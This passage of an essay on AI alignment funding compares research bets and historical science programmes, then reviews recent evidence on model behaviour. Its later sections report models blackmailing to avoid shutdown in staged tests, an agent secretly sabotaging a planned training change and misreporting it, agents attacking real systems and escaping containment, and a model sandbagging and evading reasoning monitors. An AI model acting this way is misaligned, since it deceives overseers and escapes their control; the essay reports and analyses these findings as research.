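reconstruction: *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

training penalty: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*)

The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*. During training, an algorithm adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make the penalty small. The first part of the penalty rises if the features lose information about the model's activity, and the second rises if many features are active at once. Researchers set λ to balance the two. They hope each feature will then correspond to something people can name. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

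The penalty does not reward features for being the ones that the model uses or the ones that safety researchers need. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of detectors for harmful requests, including kinds of request absent from the detectors' training data. A linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in *x*, did better than detectors built from autoencoder features. The team gave sparse autoencoders less priority and moved towards other interpretability methods.

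This came only about a year and a half after the first promising results on language models. The cost is hard to estimate because most of the work took place inside companies. Google DeepMind said its large public collection of autoencoders, released in 2024, took about 15% as much computing power as training one of the models the autoencoders were built to analyze.

The result did not show that the method was useless. That same month, Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it is a poor tool for investigators who don't yet know what they are looking for. Both findings would make sense if autoencoders help people form hypotheses and simpler methods are better for testing them.

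Interpretability research has kept growing, from roughly 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in it, has raised $50 million from investors. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called natural language autoencoders, which turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Auditors who used it before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model thought it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of ordinary use. A fluent description of what a model is doing can still be wrong, so auditors need other evidence too. Interpretability now helps answer particular questions about a model, which is much less than the full reverse-engineering Anthropic originally bet on.

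### A programme that changed its plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, who designed it, assumed that mathematical proof could replace trust in an AI system. People would first write a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and state exactly which outcomes were unacceptable. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the chance of an unacceptable outcome in the model stayed below a set limit. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would need to know the system's goals. The approach depends on the model being accurate, because the proof does not cover anything the model leaves out.

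ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single new organisation to develop the machine learning. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and put more effort into the mathematical tools. General-purpose AI models were improving so quickly at mathematics and programming that a purpose-built system looked less necessary.

Dropping a component before paying for it is a cheap way to correct a mistake. But the change was about who should build the AI system, and it left the main assumption unresolved. Although electricity grids are fairly well understood, nobody knows whether people can write a good enough mathematical model of the settings in which a general-purpose AI agent works, or specify precisely enough what it must not do there.

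### Which bets were tested

The table compares the main bets. The times are approximate, because doubts usually grow gradually.

| Bet | Commitment | Time until serious doubt or change | Was the main assumption tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's theory of reliable agents | A few million dollars a year | Four years, from outside | Partly |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Its largest research effort | Under four years | Partly, but in private |
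| Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI | $30 million | No clear date | Hardly at all |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 20% of computing power secured by 2023 | Ended after ten months | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mostly unpublished company spending | About 18 months | Yes, for some uses |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Under two years | Not yet |

Of the earlier bets, the one on sparse autoencoders came closest to a useful failure. The researchers compared the method with a simpler one on a practical task and published the disappointing result, which other groups could use when choosing their own methods. The researchers also kept their jobs when they changed methods. A laboratory that would have closed if its method failed might have been slower to report the result.

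Whether a project failed a test or ended early matters when a funder decides whether to back its idea again. Suppose the funder thinks an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and that a right idea would pass a fair test 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the idea fails the test, the chance that it is right falls to about 10%. If the project instead ended because its sponsor ran out of money, the chance should stay at 30%. Some cases fall in between, since sponsors are more likely to abandon work that is going badly. If such an ending is one and a half times as likely for a wrong idea as for a right one, the chance falls only to about 22%.

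Funders can make a test more likely by saying at the start what would change their minds. Dewey did this to some extent when he wrote that he would be more hopeful about MIRI's approach if somebody used complete mathematical descriptions to solve problems in existing AI systems, or if learning from people ran into serious trouble.

### Does money lead research or follow it?

A dataset compiled in 2026 lists 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Its compiler also counted papers in 23 directions by searching a large preprint archive for key phrases, and concluded that funding and research attention rarely rise and fall at the same time and that one often follows the other by years.

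Interpretability is the most striking example, with about 37 times as many papers as it would have if each grant dollar produced the field's average number of papers. But the dataset contains only about $1 million of interpretability grants and excludes what companies spend on their own researchers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done much of the best-known work, so the gap may mean only that the funding for this research didn't come through grants.

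The record of grants is also incomplete. The compiler found $763.6 million in 79 entries, while another database of AI safety funding contains over 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. Some of the 79 entries are a funder's total for a year, and others are government budgets announced for several years ahead. The record lists no grants for evaluations before 2024, although the organisation that became METR was already evaluating models in 2022 and must have had funding.

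The labels given to research directions can also obscure whether funding came before the research. Redwood Research received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 but did not set out its AI control agenda until 2023, so much of the earlier money probably paid for other research. That money counts as control funding only because of Redwood's later work, which makes control appear to be a direction where funding came first and papers became common later. Research on the theory of reliable agents appears newer than it is, because its current name, "agent foundations", is rare in the archive before 2024, although MIRI had been doing the work for a decade.

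Even the overall trend in funding depends on what one counts. In the dataset, annual technical safety funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), the main funder, falls from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of safety papers published each year rises from 351 to 2,191. Coefficient's figure for its 2024 funding, however, is $168 million, because it includes security and field-building. The compiler concluded that governments had overtaken philanthropy as funders around 2023, but all the government money in the dataset comes to about $339 million, which is less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone.

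There is good evidence that AI safety research has grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. Safety's share of these papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Using a share accounts for the growth of machine learning as a whole. The model will have misclassified some papers, and its definition of safety is broad, but only a very large error could produce a 25-fold rise.

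This evidence doesn't settle whether funding leads research or follows it. Funding and paper counts both grew quickly after ChatGPT made AI a public concern, so they may have grown for the same reason. RLHF suggests that research can sometimes grow without grants. The dataset contains no individual grants for it, but papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became a standard commercial technique. A better test would need yearly spending for each research direction, including spending by companies, and would need to label each grant by what its recipient planned to do at the time.

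### Few cases, and chosen ones

A sceptic can object that these are a handful of cases out of thousands, remembered because something dramatic happened. People rarely write about a grant that paid for three years of sound, unremarkable research. The dataset records only 14 closures or changes of focus, by ten organisations, so most of the groups in it have had neither. It probably also misses many small projects that ended quietly.

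The objection is right about success rates. If five randomly chosen bets all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%, since at that rate all five would fail about one time in twenty. At a success rate of 5%, all five would fail about 77% of the time. Even a portfolio with a 5% success rate could be good if one success were worth enough, so a short run of failures can't show that funders are choosing badly.

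The selection also leaves out bets that went better. Redwood received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, and its work on control is now an established research area that other laboratories have taken up. Including Redwood would make the record look better, but choosing it because its work spread would be just as selective. Wide adoption also doesn't prove that a method will work on much stronger systems.

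A single case can still show that a public promise of computing power may be worthless, or that a research team can discover a method's weaknesses within two years and publish them. To learn how often such things happen, a funder could use the database of 4,500 grants to draw a random sample of those above a certain size from, say, 2018 to 2022. Before looking at the results, reviewers would record the assumptions about alignment behind each grant, using only documents from the time. The review would cost very little compared with what funders now commit in a month.

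## Funding ahead of understanding in other sciences

Alignment research is too young for any review of old grants to show what slow work eventually produces. Other sciences have longer records, and in some of them governments spent large sums before researchers knew what a solution would look like.

### A test of readiness

US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought governments would soon have to choose between whole fields of science, and in 1963 he proposed criteria for doing so. His essay was published for American physicists as *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, later reprinted it for grant administrators in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist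 Administrator*.

Weinberg asked whether a field is "ready for exploitation" and whether its scientists are competent, which only specialists can answer. He asked three more questions that outsiders should help to answer, about the field's value to technology, to neighbouring sciences and to society. He thought a field needed good answers to the first two questions before it could expect large sums, but that these were not enough on their own.

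Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous will rate the social value of alignment research very highly, so the doubt is whether the field is ready. Weinberg had a similar doubt about the behavioural sciences. He thought their researchers were good and their subject bore on every part of human life, but he wasn't sure they could see how to attack its important problems. He thought it right that these sciences received little money, because they lacked "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure". People who say alignment lacks a shared paradigm are making much the same complaint. On Weinberg's test, that would be a reason to keep the field small for now, however much depends on it.

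But readiness is hard to judge, as his own ratings show:

| Field | Weinberg's view of its readiness | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology | Highest marks, with hope for treating cancer | Led to many modern cancer drugs |
| Breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use | Very ripe, and achievable in 10 to 15 years | Still supply very little of the world's electricity |
| Human spaceflight | "Somewhat unclear", because of radiation and weightlessness | Astronauts landed on the moon in 1969 |
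| Controlled nuclear fusion | Much further off than people thought when a large American effort began in 1952 | Still no commercial power plant |

Weinberg's assessment of his own field, nuclear energy, was his least accurate, though cheap uranium and fears about nuclear weapons also held breeder reactors back. He admitted his bias towards nuclear energy, and in the same essay he warned that specialists on funding panels tend to share enthusiasms. He wanted panels to include people from neighbouring fields, who can help judge whether a result would matter but are less able to judge whether it is close. Alignment funders have the same difficulty, since most of the people who know whether interpretability could use a large sum well are interpretability researchers.

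### The moon and cancer

President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, and NASA achieved it eight years later. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*, the cancer centre's president, Craig Thompson, calls this mainly a feat of engineering, because NASA had "all the necessary physics knowledge in hand". Some things were still unknown, including the effects of weightlessness that worried Weinberg, but NASA could state the question and test it directly. In 1965 two astronauts spent almost two weeks in orbit, longer than a trip to the moon and back. Alignment researchers sometimes use Apollo as a measure of how difficult their problem might be. Apollo was difficult, but the structure of the problem was clear, so NASA could turn money into progress quickly.

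Five months after the moon landing, the *Washington Post* ran a full-page advertisement addressed to President Nixon that read, "You can cure cancer." In 1971 he called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in Aberlin, *Shooting for the Moon*). That December he signed the National Cancer Act, a $1.6 billion programme.

Many scientists had opposed the idea. Cook, in a blog post about the advertisement, quotes objections from James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University. Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

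The Act increased funding, created a network of cancer centres and gave the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, authority over national planning. The institute's budget grew from $227 million in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980 and $7.3 billion in 2023, according to The Hill's *America's war on cancer rages on from Nixon's salvo to Biden's moonshot*. Adjusted for inflation, the budget had slightly more than doubled by 1980 and roughly quadrupled by 2023.

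Norman Sharpless, a later director of the institute, says many of the Act's supporters expected a cure within five to ten years, and he thinks the rapid success of antibiotics had misled them. Within a decade critics were calling the Act a failure, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016). The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, partly because smoking was causing more lung cancer.

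Many of the benefits took decades to arrive. Doctors can now routinely cure childhood leukaemia, and targeted drugs and immunotherapies help patients with some other cancers live longer. Gleevec, one of the best-known targeted drugs, reached patients in 2001, thirty years after the Act. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) notes that its maker relied on decades of publicly funded research into gene mutations and cell signalling. Sharpless likewise credits today's progress to five decades of basic research.

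Historians and scientists disagree about the Act partly because they judge it at different times. Rettig published his history of the Act, *Cancer Crusade*, in 1977, 24 years before Gleevec. Both groups also have to guess what would have happened without the Act, since biology would still have received public money and might have produced many of the same treatments. They also differ on whether to judge the Act by the cure its supporters promised or by the knowledge it paid for. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* calls the Act transformational but also "unrealistically ambitious and not ambitious enough". Several of the Act's warmest defenders run cancer centres or have run the institute, so they have reasons to see the money as well spent.

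Some critics think the Act targeted the wrong part of the problem. *It's time to trade the moonshot mentality for a new National Cancer Plan*, an opinion piece in The Hill, criticizes the Act for fixating on a cure and letting at most 5% of the money, which would be $80 million, go to prevention and control. Doctors already knew by 1971 that smoking caused lung cancer, and they could have prevented many deaths without learning more about how tumours grow. Alignment spending may repeat this mistake by neglecting practical precautions. A company can isolate its models properly during tests, or secure its computers, without a theory of what it means for a model to have a goal.

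### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Large budgets help with a neglected problem only if scientists are willing to move to it. The economist Kyle Myers measured how willing they are, using NIH data, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He studied competitions in which the NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and looked at which scientists chose to apply. An algorithm compared each call for proposals with a scientist's earlier papers. For two documents *a* and *b*:

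similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ (weight of topic *j* in *a*) × (weight of topic *j* in *b*)

A topic has a high weight if the document uses it often and few other documents do. Myers then estimated how much extra money it took to make up for lower similarity, allowing for the number of competitors a scientist expected.

Expected funding had to increase fourfold to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The move is small. In an example from Myers's online appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is then roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019),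 Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change 30% of their work, much more than any common NIH grant.

When scientists decide whether to apply for funding, similarity to their past work matters far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of similarity is about 100 times larger for the scientists whose work is closest to the call than for those at the 80th percentile. A funder who announces a new subject will therefore attract mostly people who already work on closely related subjects. This is a problem for anyone who holds the missing-theory view, because the most important subjects may not have any closely related fields yet.

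The grants did change what the winners studied. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals, so they hadn't just relabelled their old work. Both effects faded after four to five years. The change in subject counts somewhat against Wentworth's prediction that large sums would mostly buy alignment research in name only, although the NIH has reviewers who know the subject.

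At $4 million each, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 would move 250 such scientists. The price for alignment could be much lower. Biologists often own individual machines that cost over $100,000, while a machine learning researcher can use the same chips for a new subject. The NIH also uses these calls partly to fill gaps that scientists have neglected, so the subjects may be unusually unattractive. But a good machine learning researcher can earn far more at an AI company than a biologist can earn from most alternatives to a grant, which could raise the price.

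Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. That cost alone is therefore not a reason for funders to let scientists choose all their own subjects.

### Where the benefits appeared

Azoulay and colleagues studied what companies gained from NIH grants. This is hard to measure because the NIH may give more money to areas that were about to produce discoveries anyway. They got around this by using the way the NIH chooses grants. Reviewers score applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order until its money runs out, so which applications win near the cut-off is largely luck.

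They looked at the 25 applications on each side of the cut-off. A research area, meaning one disease studied with one set of scientific methods in a given year, should win about half of its applications in that range. An area that won more than half had received a windfall:

windfall = money received near the cut-off − money expected if half the applications there had won

Across 14,085 such areas, an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents on related work, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about zero to 5.4. A comparison that used all the differences in funding, not only the windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, so the effect is probably real. But it took about $130 million to produce one more patent on a drug that had reached the final stage of trials or gone further.

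The extra $10 million from the NIH produced about 1.4 patents for the funded disease and 2.2 for other diseases (some patents count in both groups, so the figures add up to more than the total of 2.7). Azoulay and colleagues found that the estimates changed little when they allowed for differences between research areas, and they suggest that the NIH may have been unable to predict which areas had the most potential. If it couldn't, alignment funders, who have a much shorter record, will probably struggle too, which is another reason to fund a variety of work.

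The NIH aims to improve health in general, so a cancer grant that leads to a heart drug still serves that goal. An alignment funder has a narrower goal, and results useful elsewhere may mostly improve commercial products or help companies build more powerful systems.

### Where the comparison fails

A cancer drug that arrives thirty years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. Alignment research may have a deadline. If the chance that dangerous AI arrives is *h* in every year, the chance that a result which takes *t* years will come in time is (1 − *h*)^*t*:

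| Years to a useful result | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |

So even if the cancer money was well spent, alignment money may not be. Alignment research could be much faster than cancer research, though. Researchers can copy a model and repeat a test exactly, which doctors can't do with a patient, and some useful experiments take less than an hour. A deadline also makes one of Myers's findings less worrying, because a change of subject that lasts only five years may be long enough.

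Weinberg's readiness test is harder to apply to alignment research than to cancer research, because some alignment research may bring dangerous AI closer. The sub-problems that researchers know how to attack, such as stopping a model from making things up, are often ones that AI companies will pay to solve anyway. A philanthropist who funds only these may pay for work that would have happened without the grant, and may also speed up AI.

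Wentworth pointed out that alignment has no equivalent of clinical trials. Even a good equivalent might mislead researchers. Tumours can evolve resistance to a drug but can't recognise that they are in a trial, whereas models might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

Funders can still usefully ask Weinberg's question about each sub-problem separately. A large grant makes sense when researchers have a clear line of attack and companies won't pay. If researchers lack a clear line of attack, cancer research suggests that money for basic research can eventually make a field ready, but a crash programme with a promised date is a bad way to spend it. High stakes justify paying more people to look for a line of attack, which costs far less than funding the work as though they had already found one.

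A funder who is waiting for the science to mature still has little reason to underfund measures such as better isolation of AI systems, which would repeat the neglect of prevention. These measures may, however, fail to contain systems that are much more capable.

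## What recent AI systems show about the problem

AI companies release new models every few months, so alignment researchers get evidence about their problem much faster than cancer researchers did. Supporters of all four views cite results from 2025 and 2026. But a finding favours one view only if it was less likely under the others, and some of the best-known findings were expected by almost everybody.

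### Better scores with each generation

Jan Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", is one of the most hopeful accounts. Leike had been nervous in early 2025 because companies were using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns from a score. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied, and in staged scenarios most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a memo inside Anthropic about these concerns, and says the memo "didn't age well".

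Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on this audit than the models Anthropic released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike's main lesson was that simple fixes work. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to almost zero.

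Scores kept improving in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best audit scores of any model so far. Anthropic had also added test scenarios modelled on real incidents, as people with the iteration view recommend.

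These are the companies' own measures, and Anthropic uses the audit to guide its repairs, so scores may improve faster than alignment does. The other views also allow for such progress. People with the oversight-limit view expect repairs to work as long as humans can check the results, and people with the missing-theory view can accept that training can reduce visible faults. The results are mainly evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning would make models steadily and visibly worse, as Leike once feared.

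Better scores also don't guarantee less danger. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. If the rate of misbehaviour halves while companies run five times as many agents, there will be two and a half times as many failures.

### What a fresh search found

The repairs worked on failures researchers already knew about. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for new failures and found four kinds: AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled records to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

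In one scenario, an AI company planned to train a model in a way the agent running the experiment had objected to. As the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run it disabled the planned change, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when its supervisor asked directly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team.

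Successive versions of Claude Opus did not improve steadily on this test. Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Twenty runs per model are too few to rank them, and Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that never interferes secretly in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time.

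Someone with the iteration view would see a list of new faults to fix, while someone with the missing-theory view would say that fixing the blackmail behavior had not taught the models a general reluctance to override people. The data fit both readings, but researchers could choose between them by fixing two of the four failures and seeing whether the other two also became rarer.

### Why Anthropic's rating got worse

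Anthropic also publishes ratings of the risk that misaligned models will contribute to a catastrophe. The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models in use that summer. In a later risk update, Anthropic noted that a model had been willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of it had occasionally hidden what they did. The ratings also appear in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models.

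| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Spring 2026 | A newer model | Very low, but higher than before |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gave good reasons for its rating. The model had better audit scores than any earlier Claude model. It tried to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, always to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed six days later that some of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

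Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty after these disclosures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The rating stayed at "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, although that model had even better audit scores. In separate tests as a coding and computer-use agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, though it was tested without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

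Scores and confidence therefore moved in opposite directions, which fits the oversight-limit view quite well. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic starts its argument from the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. That claim becomes harder to defend as models improve, even if their goals stay the same. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may already be better at this, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. But a supporter of the iteration view can answer that Anthropic found a mistake within months, published it and widened its tests.

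"Low" is also the developer's own judgement. METR independently reviewed the 2025 assessment, but when it tested Opus 5.5 before release, it examined how much the model might speed up AI research and didn't try to assess the model's alignment (METR, 2026).

### Leike and Hubinger

Evan Hubinger discussed the question with Leike, his colleague at Anthropic, before publishing *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025. They agree on much of the evidence. Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, and he expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults that people can easily detect. Leike accepts that nobody has worked out how to supervise systems whose actions people can't understand, though neither of them thinks models have reached that point.

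They differ more over how much the recent progress should reassure anyone. In early 2024 Hubinger had described three ways in which training might produce dangerous goals:

| Possible cause | His 2024 estimate that it would be catastrophic | What he thought in late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to predict text creates a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Researchers have met only an easy version |
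| Training on long real-world tasks rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Researchers have hardly met it yet |

He fears the last one most. A model that learns to run a business for years will do better if it gathers money and influence and avoids being shut down. With enough training of this kind, it might become an agent with lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to fake good behaviour so that nobody changed those goals, and training based only on results could not correct them. Developers haven't yet done much training of this kind, so good results from today's models are little evidence of what it would produce.

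The misaligned characters that researchers have found were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions. Hubinger expects this to change. A weak model playing a villain may copy the AI villains of fiction, but a much stronger one could imitate what it thinks a real superintelligence would be like and hide its intentions better.

Like Carlsmith, Leike wants developers to aim first for a trustworthy automated researcher instead of tackling the hardest version of the problem directly. He expects that people can read its work because the research is in their own field, and he thinks developers can get there from current models in a series of small steps. But his team spent much of 2025 on tasks that lack clear right answers and made little progress, without really knowing why. A reader of his essay added that copies of one model will tend to make the same subtle errors, so they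 can't check each other as independent research groups do.

Hubinger supports the same plan but doesn't want people to rely on it for the hard parts. Human researchers will probably still be needed when those problems arrive, and people who haven't worked on them won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. His argument favours funding work on failures that models don't show yet. He suggests creating these failures deliberately in test models, where researchers know what is wrong and can see whether a repair works.

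### When checks become less reliable

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had reduced covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made models behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

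Later evidence is mixed. Leike wrote that when Anthropic removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. This was more than for any other model, yet Gemini was also the only one that often interfered secretly. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

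Many models reason in writing before they act, and companies monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor this way than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide.

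OpenAI published this finding together with its claim that Astra is better aligned, and it is hard to assess either separately. If monitors catch a share *c* of all misbehaviour, then:

flags = misbehaviour × *c*

Half as many flags could mean that misbehaviour has halved, or that it is unchanged and *c*, the share of it that gets flagged, has halved. There is no evidence that *c* fell that far, since monitors also have access to the model's actions. But when *c* is falling by an unknown amount, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it seems.

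People with the oversight-limit view can claim to have predicted this. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. People with the iteration view might have expected monitoring to improve along with the models.

The cause could also be a decision by the company. Astra reportedly uses a design that runs the same layers of the network several times before writing the next word, which may let a model do more of its reasoning without text. According to Fortune (2026), several experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. If such a standard is feasible, the problem is at least partly one of coordination,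 as people with the institutions view would say.

### The incidents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July helped each other. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. All three technical views are consistent with METR's conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

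In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, the models worked alone, stuck to the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide evidence, according to Anthropic, and some tried to stop. The tests were misconfigured and the targets were real, but labelling the targets correctly might not have prevented the attacks. When Anthropic altered the record of one case to make it clearer that the target was not simulated, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

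An accident of this kind requires both a model that attacks and a route to a real target. If a model attacks in 1% of runs and isolation fails in 1%, and the two are unrelated, harm follows in one run in 10,000. Halving either rate halves the harm, so a funder should ask which is cheaper to reduce rather than which was the true cause. For now, that may well be the isolation failures. This reasoning fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's, where the agents got out of an environment meant to contain them. More capable models will find more ways out, so the two rates may not stay unrelated.

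Other lapses had little to do with a model's goals. The Next Web reported that a route to several Anthropic models stayed open for weeks, and that for about two of those weeks Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, ran on it without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. A complete theory of machine goals would not have prevented this lapse, which Anthropic ended by closing the route on the day it learned of it.

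The evidence that commercial haste caused these failures is only circumstantial. OpenAI began to release Astra on the same day it announced the decline in monitoring, and Anthropic had earlier weakened its promise to pause. But a slow and careful company can also misconfigure a test. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision suggests that competition does not always win. The test result also counts against steady progress between generations, because OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its scope only weeks before.

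Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and that "risk is very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer. By this estimate, technical work and better institutions are both valuable, and each makes the other more useful.

### Behaviour nobody predicted

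In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, it praised Nazis, gave harmful advice or wrote that AI should enslave people. This didn't happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. Other researchers surveyed before publication found the results very surprising.

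Within months, OpenAI researchers offered an explanation. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a pattern inside the model that was associated with villainous characters and became more active after such training. The model had apparently learned to play a bad character as well as to write bad code. A few hundred good examples were enough to repair it. Researchers at Anthropic later found a similar effect when models learned to cheat in training. They could reduce it with inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model that cheating is acceptable in that exercise so that it no longer associates cheating with being bad.

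People with the missing-theory view expect surprises like this, and the original result supports their view. The follow-up work supports it less, because experiments on current systems produced both a useful concept and a fix. But researchers explained the behaviour only after observing it. Hubinger wants research that predicts how a model will behave from how its developers train it, which would be a much stricter test. If researchers could predict which harmless-looking training data would make a model malicious, the field would no longer lack basic concepts in the same way.

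Conceptual arguments written before today's systems existed have also been right about some important things, though wrong about others. In early 2023 Hubinger and his co-authors argued that a model trained only to predict text would remain a predictor and not become an agent with its own goals. That has held as models have grown, so Hubinger has lowered his estimate of that danger. According to many older arguments, an intelligent machine would pursue a single goal ruthlessly, but today's models mostly don't.

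### What researchers say in surveys

One large survey that asked about the difficulty of alignment predates all this evidence. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, though it put each question to only some of them. Those asked about alignment read a short argument that a capable AI system might pursue the wrong objective, then compared this problem with other problems in AI. Of these respondents, 36% rated it "harder" and 21% "much harder". More than half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think work on it was more valuable today than work on other AI problems.

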